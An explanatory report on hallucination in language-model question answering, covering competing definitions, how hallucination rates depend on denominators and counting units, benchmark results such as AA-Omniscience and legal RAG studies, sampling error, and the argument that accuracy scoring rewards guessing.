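# Hallucination in language-model question answering, and why studies often fail to report it

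## What counts as a hallucinated answer

Researchers call a false or unsupported statement in a large language model's answer a hallucination when it reads like established fact. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word. Its developers first fit it to a very large body of writing, until it can assign a probability to every possible next piece after a given passage. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. When a user types a question, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The result is usually fluent and often right.

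In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, and nothing in the replies would have led a reader to doubt them. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the statistics of language, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They don't blame the word-by-word method, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

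### Memory, documents and retrieval

In the "closed-book" setting, a model answers using only what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In another setting, the user supplies a document, such as a drug leaflet, and asks for an answer from it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a collection or the web for relevant documents, and the model then answers from the search results.

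Access to tools greatly affects how often models answer correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models without tools on 1,000 short factual questions, chosen partly for their difficulty. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly. With search and other tools, performance was nearly perfect.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that even with retrieval, a model can misread a document or fail to settle a conflict between a document and its own memory. In one of their constructed cases, a model is asked for the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved page explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital, but the model answers "Freedstadt".

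### Correct, wrong or declined

A model asked a factual question with one right answer can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Haas and colleagues use these three grades, following OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA test, as does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Some benchmarks (standard test sets) add a fourth label to "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds "partially correct". For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a table counts as no attempt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds "unknown" for cases where the grader, itself a language model, cannot tell whether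 the answer matches the key.

Abstention should be graded separately because two models can get the same share of questions right but hallucinate at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description in 38.8% of responses. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%. The remaining responses were abstentions, about 31% for Llama and under 3% for Gemma.

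In practice, the line between answering and abstaining is unclear. Haas and colleagues' grading instructions give the example of a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The instructions count a reply as not attempted if it names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other daughter's name. Suggesting that a child may be called James counts as incorrect, even with advice to check, because the reply commits to a wrong name. The grading prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) has the same rule for hedged errors.

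A reply can abstain from answering and still contain false statements. For *PhantomBench* (2026), researchers asked models about concepts that do not exist and manually reviewed 64 of the abstaining replies. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of the 64 (17.2%) contained something false or non-existent.

A wrong answer stated without hedging, like the three birthdays, is a hallucination under almost any definition. Definitions differ on whether a hedged answer such as "it may be James" also counts.

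### Factuality and faithfulness

So far, this report has used "wrong" to mean factually false, but "hallucination" first had a different meaning in the field. Liu and colleagues trace the term to 2019 work on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the input document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models began to answer from memory, without a source document, the term also came to cover false statements about the world.

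A hallucinated answer can contain a factuality error, which is a statement that conflicts with what is true in the world, or a faithfulness error, which is a statement that the supplied or retrieved source does not support, whether or not it is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Anthropic measures the two kinds of error separately, with a closed-book test for facts and a score for "input hallucination", which covers misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages.

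Much of the literature uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, but their meaning has changed. In the older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, while Kalai and colleagues use the term to include contradictions of external reality.

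An example shows the difference between an answer being true and being supported. Suppose a patient asks which vitamin can run low in people who take metformin, a common diabetes drug, for years. The right answer is vitamin B12.

Suppose the system must answer from a clinic leaflet that lists only stomach upset as a side effect. If the model answers "B12", the answer is true but the leaflet does not support it, so this is a faithfulness error but not a factuality error. It does no medical harm here, but the patient now believes the leaflet warns about B12, and a nurse using the system to check the leaflet would miss the omission.

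If the leaflet contains a misprint, "vitamin B6", and the model repeats it, the answer is faithful to its source but false. Comparing the answer with the leaflet would not reveal the error.

A correct answer can still come with a false citation. The model may correctly answer "B12" but cite a trial that never took place, complete with authors, journal and year. This is a factuality error, and a quick search should expose it. Or the model may cite a real paper on metformin and body weight that never mentions vitamins. This is a faithfulness error, and it is harder to catch because the link works and only someone who reads the paper will notice. Both replies would count as correct under the grading rules of Haas and colleagues, because graders judge only the direct answer and ignore extra material unless it contradicts the key.

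### The dispute over the definition

Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as hallucinations. The broadest definition includes any error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives a formal version from an earlier mathematical paper. Let *f*(*s*) be the one correct output for an input *s*, and let *h*[*i*](*s*) be the model's output after training stage *i*. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage *i*, there is at least one input *s* for which *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

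The best reason for such a broad definition is that applying it requires only an answer key. Nobody has to judge the model's tone or find out what it read in training, and a patient who acts on a wrong answer may come to harm however it was phrased. But the definition groups together very different responses. Taken strictly, the formula makes "I don't know" a hallucination, since that also differs from *f*(*s*). Benchmarks are less strict in practice. Jackson and colleagues, for example, treat every incorrect answer as a hallucination but exclude abstentions. Even then, an arithmetic slip counts as a hallucination just as an invented trial does. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) instead distinguishes mistakes, such as wrong logic or an incorrect answer, from hallucinations, such as invented facts and unsupported claims.

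A second camp defines hallucination as an answer that lacks support. Bang and colleagues argue that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and sometimes controversial, whereas hallucination depends on whether the answer is consistent with the model's training data or the user's input. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that is false, but they do not call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If another model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris", they do call that a hallucination, even though it is true. The remedies also differ, since a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but it needs new facts to correct outdated answers.

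This argument suits engineers, who have to know what went wrong, better than it suits readers. The definition excludes falsehoods that the model learned from its training data, which mislead readers just as much. The definition is also hard to apply, because training sets differ from model to model. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that the models were trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) observes that unsupported content from a model's memory can be helpful background when it is true, and reports that later work on language models had narrowed "hallucination" to non-factual or unverifiable statements.

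The narrowest definition counts only confident errors as hallucinations. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) defend it in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* on the grounds that a wrong answer is more dangerous when stated flatly, because the reader gets no cue to check it. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that fluency would be useless as a criterion because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual evaluations for not separating confident wrong answers from those given with open uncertainty.

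The distinction greatly affects the count of hallucinated answers. Kim and colleagues tested two small models on closed-book questions, using many rewordings and instructions. The models expressed uncertainty on 2% of the questions they got wrong. That share rose to 32% when the researchers added an instruction inviting the reply "I don't know".

Confidence here refers to an answer's wording, not to the model's internal certainty, which researchers estimate from its output probabilities. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions that the model could otherwise answer and found high measured certainty in 9% to 43% of them, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had earlier found about 20% in one setting. A definition that required high internal certainty would exclude most of these errors. Under a definition based on wording, a model could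 avoid having any answer counted as hallucinated by adding "please verify this" to each one. To prevent this, a hedged commitment to a wrong answer still counts as incorrect.

Applied to the metformin question, the three definitions give these verdicts:

| Answer | Any error | Unsupported content | Confident error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B12", from a leaflet that does not mention vitamins | No | Yes | No |
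| "B6", copied from a misprinted leaflet | Yes | No | Yes |
| "B12", crediting an invented trial | The citation | The citation | The citation |
| "B12", crediting a real paper that does not discuss vitamins | The citation | The citation | The citation |
| "I'm not sure, but it may be B6", from memory | Yes | Yes | No |

Liu and colleagues try to unify the rival definitions. They argue that every evaluation assumes a reference world *W* that fixes what is true, a view of the part of it that the model can see, and a policy *P* for conflicts between sources. A function *T* then marks each claim *c* in an answer to input *x* as true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) is false for at least one claim. In their opening example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional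 and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

This mostly settles the dispute between "any error" and "unsupported content", since the two sides disagree mainly over *W*. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also holds that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. Two issues remain open. First, a claim that the leaflet doesn't address is labelled unknown, and so isn't counted as a hallucination, unless the evaluator declares the leaflet complete. Second, the scheme does not make an answer's tone decisive. Liu and colleagues reply to the confidence camp that a web-browsing agent that has failed to notice a "Submit" button may properly say it is unsure and will still fail at its task. That is true, but it concerns whether the system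 is useful, not whether it misleads a reader who has been told of the doubt.

### The word itself

Many writers dislike the term "hallucination". In psychology, it means seeing or hearing something that is not there (Alansari and Luqman, 2025, *Large Language Models Hallucination*). A language model that invents a trial has not misperceived anything. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for definitions of "AI hallucination" and found inconsistent usage and several alternative names.

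"Confabulation" is the clinical word for false stories that fill gaps in memory with no intent to deceive. It fits the birthday case well, though it still likens the model to a human mind, and Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist however the question is reworded. "Fabrication" is plainer, and about 40% of the researchers in a study cited by Kim and colleagues preferred it. It suits an invented citation better than a misread leaflet, and to some people it implies intent. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" in 2024, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to truth. They argue that the model was never trying to report facts, so its errors are not lapses in a normal ability to perceive them. But the label describes how the text is produced, so it applies to right answers as much as wrong ones and can't be used to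 count errors. The claim of total indifference is also questionable, because research cited by Kalai and colleagues found signals in a model's internal activity about whether its answer is accurate. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace, and they are probably right.

### A working definition

From here on, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, without signalling doubt. If the system is supposed to answer from a document, that document must support the statement. Otherwise, the best available knowledge of the world must support it. By this definition, the "B12" that the leaflet never mentioned is a hallucination, and so are both bad citations. The misprinted "B6" is also a hallucination because it is false, even though the error came from the leaflet. The hedged "B6" is an error but not a hallucination, and "I don't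 know" is an abstention.

The definition keeps Kim and colleagues' concern for readers who get no warning that an answer may be wrong, and it also covers true statements attributed to the wrong source, which matter a great deal in RAG. Published figures seldom match this definition exactly. Tests in the SimpleQA family count wrong answers as incorrect whether or not they are hedged, and they ignore false citations attached to correct answers.

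## How a hallucination rate is counted

One set of answers can yield several hallucination rates, depending on what researchers count and what they divide by, even when they agree on what a hallucination is. Suppose researchers ask two systems the same 100 factual questions. System A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 68 right and 7 wrong, and abstains on the other 25. Neither system hedges, so every wrong answer is a hallucination.

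### Choosing the denominator

Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *D* the number of questions the system declined. The total is *N* = *C* + *W* + *D*.

| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *C* / *N* | 70% | 68% |
| Wrong share of all questions | *W* / *N* | 30% | 7% |
| Wrong share of answers given | *W* / (*C* + *W*) | 30% | 9.3% |
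| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | *W* / (*W* + *D*) | 100% | 21.9% |

A is slightly more accurate than B, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. B does better in all three lower rows, by very different margins.

The share of all questions that get a false answer is useful to someone who runs a service and wants to know how many queries will end that way. A reader who has already received an answer needs the share of given answers that are false, because abstentions no longer matter to that reader. The last row gives the share of questions the system answered falsely instead of abstaining, out of those it did not answer correctly.

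That last measure is easy to misread. A system with 99 right answers and one wrong one would score 100%, the same as system A, because it never abstained. A system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 0% on all three error measures, despite an accuracy of 1%. A similar case has occurred on AA-Omniscience, which uses the last of these measures. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, at 1%.

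Anyone who knows the accuracy can convert between the two measures. The wrong share of all questions equals (1 − accuracy) × *W* / (*W* + *D*), which for system B is 0.32 × 21.9%, or 7%. Published accounts sometimes confuse the measures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for one model. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. Under the benchmark's actual formula, the model answered wrongly on 88% of the 46% of questions it did not get right, or about 40% of all questions.

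Some benchmarks use a fourth grade, "partially correct", which the formula must also account for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, counts partial answers in the denominator but not in the numerator. Changing a borderline answer's grade from "incorrect" to "partially correct" therefore lowers the hallucination rate, even though the answer is the same.

### Responses, claims and citations

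So far each question has had one short answer, which is either right or wrong. Longer answers contain many claims, and whether we count answers or claims then matters as much as the denominator. Suppose system B makes four claims in each of its 75 answers, and 7 of the answers contain one false claim each. It has hallucinated in 9.3% of its answers but in only 2.3% of its claims (7 of 300). If it padded every answer with four more true claims, the second figure would halve, but the number of false claims would stay the same.

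Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos encountered this problem with a small set of real answers in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025). They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and NotebookLM a reporting task based on 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. NotebookLM retrieves passages and cites them. The researchers wrote five prompts, from very broad to very specific, and supplied 10, 100 or all 300 documents. One of them then checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

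Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. By this count ChatGPT and Gemini tied at 40%, with NotebookLM at 13%. But a faulty Gemini response contained 4 hallucinations on average, against 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. Spread over all the responses from each tool, that comes to 1.6 hallucinations per response for Gemini, 0.6 for ChatGPT and 0.4 for NotebookLM. Gemini and ChatGPT are equal by one count and far apart by the other. (These averages assume 15 responses from Gemini and 10 from ChatGPT. Hagar and colleagues reverse the two numbers in their results, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so it must be the tool with fewer runs.)

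They also confuse hallucinations with responses when discussing severity. They rated half of the hallucinations "moderate" and another 14% "alarming", then wrote that 64% of the responses with hallucinations introduced inaccuracies or tangents. The 64% describes hallucinations, since no whole number of responses out of 12 gives that percentage. The share of responses could be higher or lower.

Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a document's audience or purpose without basis in its text, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. Counting only invented names and numbers would have missed most of the errors in the 40 responses.

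A larger study shows how much the choice of unit can change the ranking of systems. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested eight RAG systems on 317 expert-checked questions, 149 about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and 168 about a national civil code in French. Each system combined a search method, either BM25 or E5, with one of four language models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B or Mixtral-8x7B). BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 uses a neural network to compare their meaning with the question's.

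The analysis split each answer into claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. An answer counted as hallucinated if it had at least one such claim. On the GDPR questions, three systems each had 30 hallucinated answers out of 149. The totals and the pooled rates below are calculated from the published distribution of claims.

| System (GDPR questions) | Answers with a hallucinated claim | Claims per answer | Total hallucinated claims | Published claim rate | Pooled claim rate |
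|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 17.9 | 51 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 20.1% | 10.1 | 43 | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 6.9 | 33 | 3.0% | 3.2% |

The GPT-5 system has the lowest claim rate, but its answers are so long that it also has the most hallucinated claims. A lawyer reading all 149 of its answers would find these claims harder to pick out among the sound ones than the other systems' hallucinated claims. The last two columns use different averages. The pooled rate divides all hallucinated claims by all claims. The published figures seem to average the rates of individual answers, since they come with a standard deviation across answers. That method gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. The choice of average is enough to reverse the order of the Mixtral and GPT-4 systems.

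The answer-level rate rises with the number of claims in an answer. If each claim has a probability *p* of being hallucinated, independently of the others, an answer with *m* claims contains at least one hallucination with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* at 1.5% and *m* at 18, that is about 24%, not far from the 20.1% that Das and colleagues observed. A low claim-level rate can therefore still mean a high chance that a given answer contains a hallucination. The formula is only a guide, because real errors cluster. Most of the faulty answers had a single hallucinated claim, but one answer from the system that paired E5 with GPT-5 had nine.

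Across all eight systems, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 20.1% to 48.3% on the GDPR and from 8.3% to 45.8% on the civil code. These rates describe whole systems, not the language models alone. For example, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20.1% of GDPR answers with BM25 and in 36.2% with E5.

Counting by citation gives yet another rate. Take an answer with ten claims and four citations, in which one claim is false, one citation points to a paper that does not exist and another points to a real paper on a different subject. The hallucination rate is 10% by claim, 50% by citation and 100% by response. The citation rate depends on whether "hallucinated" covers only invented references or also real ones that do not support the claim. It also leaves out claims with no citation, so a system can lower its citation hallucination rate by citing less.

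### What the test questions can reveal

A hallucination rate also depends on the questions. Most factual benchmarks ask short questions with a single answer, such as a date, a name or a quantity. Graders can mark these quickly, rarely disagree, and can easily tell errors from abstentions. Finding suitable questions takes more work, because they must be hard, unambiguous and not already answered all over the web. Jackson and colleagues generated the original 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience automatically from factual statements in reliable sources, and people only reviewed and validated them. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

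Test makers pick such questions because models fail on them, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use. Changing the test can also change a model's rate. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, warns that most models score lower as a result. Published questions can also leak into training data, which would raise later models' scores. To check for this, the company compared models' net scores on its public questions with their net scores on a private set. Across 86 models, the scores had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so leakage does not seem to be distorting the results so far. Short factual questions do not test how a model handles a document, or what it adds when it has room to write several paragraphs.

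To test how a model uses documents, researchers ask it about something that the documents do not contain. The model should respond that the information is missing. It is hard to be sure that it is missing, because a long collection may mention it in passing. JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI avoided this problem in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) by filling a database with made-up people, organisations and facts, then generating documents from it with fixed templates. The database records what each document contains and leaves out, so a program can score the answers without a human or language model as judge.

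Two of Roig's twelve question types are traps. One asks about a detail that a particular document omits, such as an optional field in a form. The other asks about an entity that appears nowhere in the collection. Any specific answer about a non-existent entity must be invented, so it is the clearest evidence of hallucination a test can produce. *PhantomBench* also asks about non-existent entities, without using documents. But a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on traps, so they are of little use unless the test also includes questions that have answers.

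Roig's results show why a benchmark needs both answerable questions and trap questions. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts that were in the documents, with 91% and 90% correct. But on the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air made up an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with collections of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens (the word pieces that models process). Each model ran at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses the next token. Roig ran each combination eight times, using 172 billion tokens in total.

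| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate on trap questions | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | 0 |

At the shortest length, the median model made up an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions. The rate generally rose with document length, though the jump in the last row of the table partly reflects which models took part. GLM 4.5, for example, was not among the 11 tested at 200,000 tokens. Over the full range, Qwen3 Next rose only from 7.04% to 10.25%. Other models rose much more, including GLM 4.6, which went from the same 7.04% to 69.5%.

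These are best-case figures, because Roig reports each model at whichever temperature produced the fewest fabrications. A temperature above zero gave a lower fabrication rate in 53% of the 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, though many users choose zero in the hope of more factual answers. Some models were also more likely to repeat text endlessly at zero. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14% of questions when given 128,000 tokens of documents. Roig counts such failures separately.

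In the conclusion, Roig describes GLM 4.5 as fabricating 1.19% of answers, but that is a percentage of trap questions, which ask for something the documents lack. Nobody knows what share of real questions are traps. If 1 in 20 were, the median model would make up an answer to about 1.25% of all questions. This estimate excludes its mistakes on the other 19, which Roig's fabrication rate does not cover. The study also used only synthetic documents in English, and it tested only models available at the end of 2025, including none of the leading closed models.

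False-premise questions contain a mistaken assumption. One example in Das and colleagues asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. The user needs to hear that the assumption is wrong, so abstaining is not quite the right response, and a grader has to decide in advance whether "I don't know" passes. Such questions test whether a system will contradict its user, but not whether it knows the subject, because it may reject the premise and then explain the actual rule badly.

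The main legal benchmark had only 13 false-premise questions, too few to support a conclusion. To test whether their findings held beyond the benchmark, the researchers also ran six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert outside the team. The GDPR half had 26 false-premise questions, and all six systems hallucinated more often on those than on the set as a whole. The worst system, which combined BM25 with Llama, hallucinated on 53.9% of them. On the civil code questions, only three of the six systems did worse on false premises, and the other three did very slightly better.

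Das and colleagues take the results on the new questions as confirmation of their earlier ones. That holds for the Llama systems, which stayed near the bottom, but less well for the systems at the top. The system with BM25 and GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the civil code in the main benchmark, 8.3% of answers, but its rate on the expert's questions was 33.8%. Since new questions about the same law changed the rate fourfold, there is good reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a system.

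### Scores in late 2026

AA-Omniscience has the most useful current figures for closed-book questions because it reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately for each model. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The headline "net score" is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out a correct one and an abstention counts as zero.

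In autumn 2026, a different model led on each of the three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

The missing figures can be calculated from the published ones. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, let *c* be the accuracy. The wrong share is 0.11 × (1 − *c*), and *c* minus that share must equal 0.54, so *c* ≈ 0.59.

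| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Wrong share of right and wrong answers | about 24% | about 7% |
| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | about 69% | 11% |

These two models resemble systems A and B, but the gap in their accuracy is wider. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, so someone who can easily check every answer may prefer it. Anyone else would be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, which gives a wrong answer to about one question in 20, compared with more than one in five for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon gives even fewer wrong answers, but its accuracy is also lower. Its net score was not among the top three, and since it had so few wrong answers to subtract, it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

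Hallucination rates on this benchmark have fallen quickly in at least one line of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% on the earlier version of the test, so it rarely abstained when it lacked the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 51% for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, which still gave a wrong answer to about half the questions it did not get right. Accuracy also rose by four points, which matters because a model can cut its hallucination rate by declining more questions, including some it would have got right.

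Comparing models takes some care, even on a single leaderboard. Each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. A strong model's failures are likely to be harder questions than a weak model's, so the two rates describe behaviour on different questions. Some entries also combine two models, because Anthropic's recent models pass certain questions to another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 did so on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. Scores can also change with the grader. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the language models that mark several of its tests, and scores on its overall index rose slightly.

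None of these figures applies to a model with web search, for which faithfulness errors like those in the legal study matter more.

### Sampling error

Every rate in this section comes from a limited sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin on the hallucination rate is wider because that rate is calculated only from the questions the model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.1, there are about 960 such questions, which gives a margin of about 3 points. System B gave 7 wrong answers out of 75, so the true share of its answers that are wrong could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 18%.

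Small studies give only rough estimates of hallucination rates. In the TikTok experiment, NotebookLM hallucinated in 2 of 15 responses and Gemini in 6 of 15. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 40% and 16% to 68%. They overlap heavily, so much of the threefold difference between the tools could be due to chance. Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional.

Counting claims instead of answers gives a larger sample, since 149 answers can contain more than 2,600 claims. But claims in the same answer share a question, a set of retrieved passages and often a misunderstanding, so they provide less information than the same number of independent claims would. A model's answers can also vary considerably between runs. In Roig's study, one model at a single setting fabricated on 24.0% of trap questions on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware. Repeating runs measures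 this variation, but not how the results would change with other documents.

Readers can easily read too much into a hallucination rate of zero. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, describe a study in which clinicians rated ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 60 questions that caregivers had posted on Reddit. The clinicians found no fabricated answers but put factual accuracy at 93%, so the zero covers only fabrication, not every kind of false statement.

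If the true rate of fabrication is *p*, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in 60 answers is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance is 55% at a true rate of 1%, and drops to 5% when the true rate reaches 4.9%. Finding no fabrications in 60 answers is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 5%. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of answers. It takes about 300 answers without a fabrication to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

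## Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Accuracy scoring ranks system A above system B, even though A gives many more false answers. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argue that such scoring is a main reason hallucination persists. First, a model fitted to text produces some false statements even if the text contains none. Second, the tests that developers use afterwards give a model no credit for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. In April 2026 *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which puts the scoring argument first.

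### Errors that come from fitting text

The statistical half concerns the base model, which is the model after pretraining, its first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues assume the most favourable case, in which every statement in the training text is valid. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a statement from *E*.

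They then compare generating statements with classifying them. Imagine a pile of statements in which half come from the training distribution and half are random errors. The task is to sort the pile into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). For any base model and any error-free training distribution,

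err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will generate invalid ones. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures calibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold with the total that the training distribution gives to them.

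The proof covers two kinds of misclassification. If the model accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error's share of the pile is only half of 1/|*E*|, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the model rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement a probability at or below the 1/|*E*| threshold. A calibrated model places about as much total probability there as the training text does. The rejected valid statements can account for little of it, since each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

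Pretraining tends to make δ small. It adjusts the model to give high probability to the training text. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold up or down would improve the fit, and training that reaches a local optimum would already have made that adjustment.

The theorem extends to questions and answers, where the middle term is the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any question. A question that asks for a birthday in a fixed format has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the term is about half a percentage point.

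None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would fit ordinary text very badly, so its δ would be large. The theorem rules out only a base model that is both well calibrated and free of errors on things it cannot classify.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts without a pattern. Kalai and colleagues model these as questions that each have one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of every other answer. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help predict the next person's. In this model, each training example contains either the correct answer or "I don't know", and there is only one way to write each answer.

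Suppose there are *N* training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the examples, divided by *N*. Let |*E*_c| be the number of wrong answers to question *c*. Whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, ignoring the formula's corrections. The correction for sample size can be large. For a perfectly calibrated model and the same 20% rate, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million. With 10,000 examples, the correction exceeds 90 percentage points, so the lower bound falls below zero and guarantees no errors.

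The singleton rate estimates how much the training data has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday examples in a collection concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of new examples will concern people who are not in the collection at all. The model's errors occur on these missing people, and it may remember the birthdays it has seen once perfectly well.

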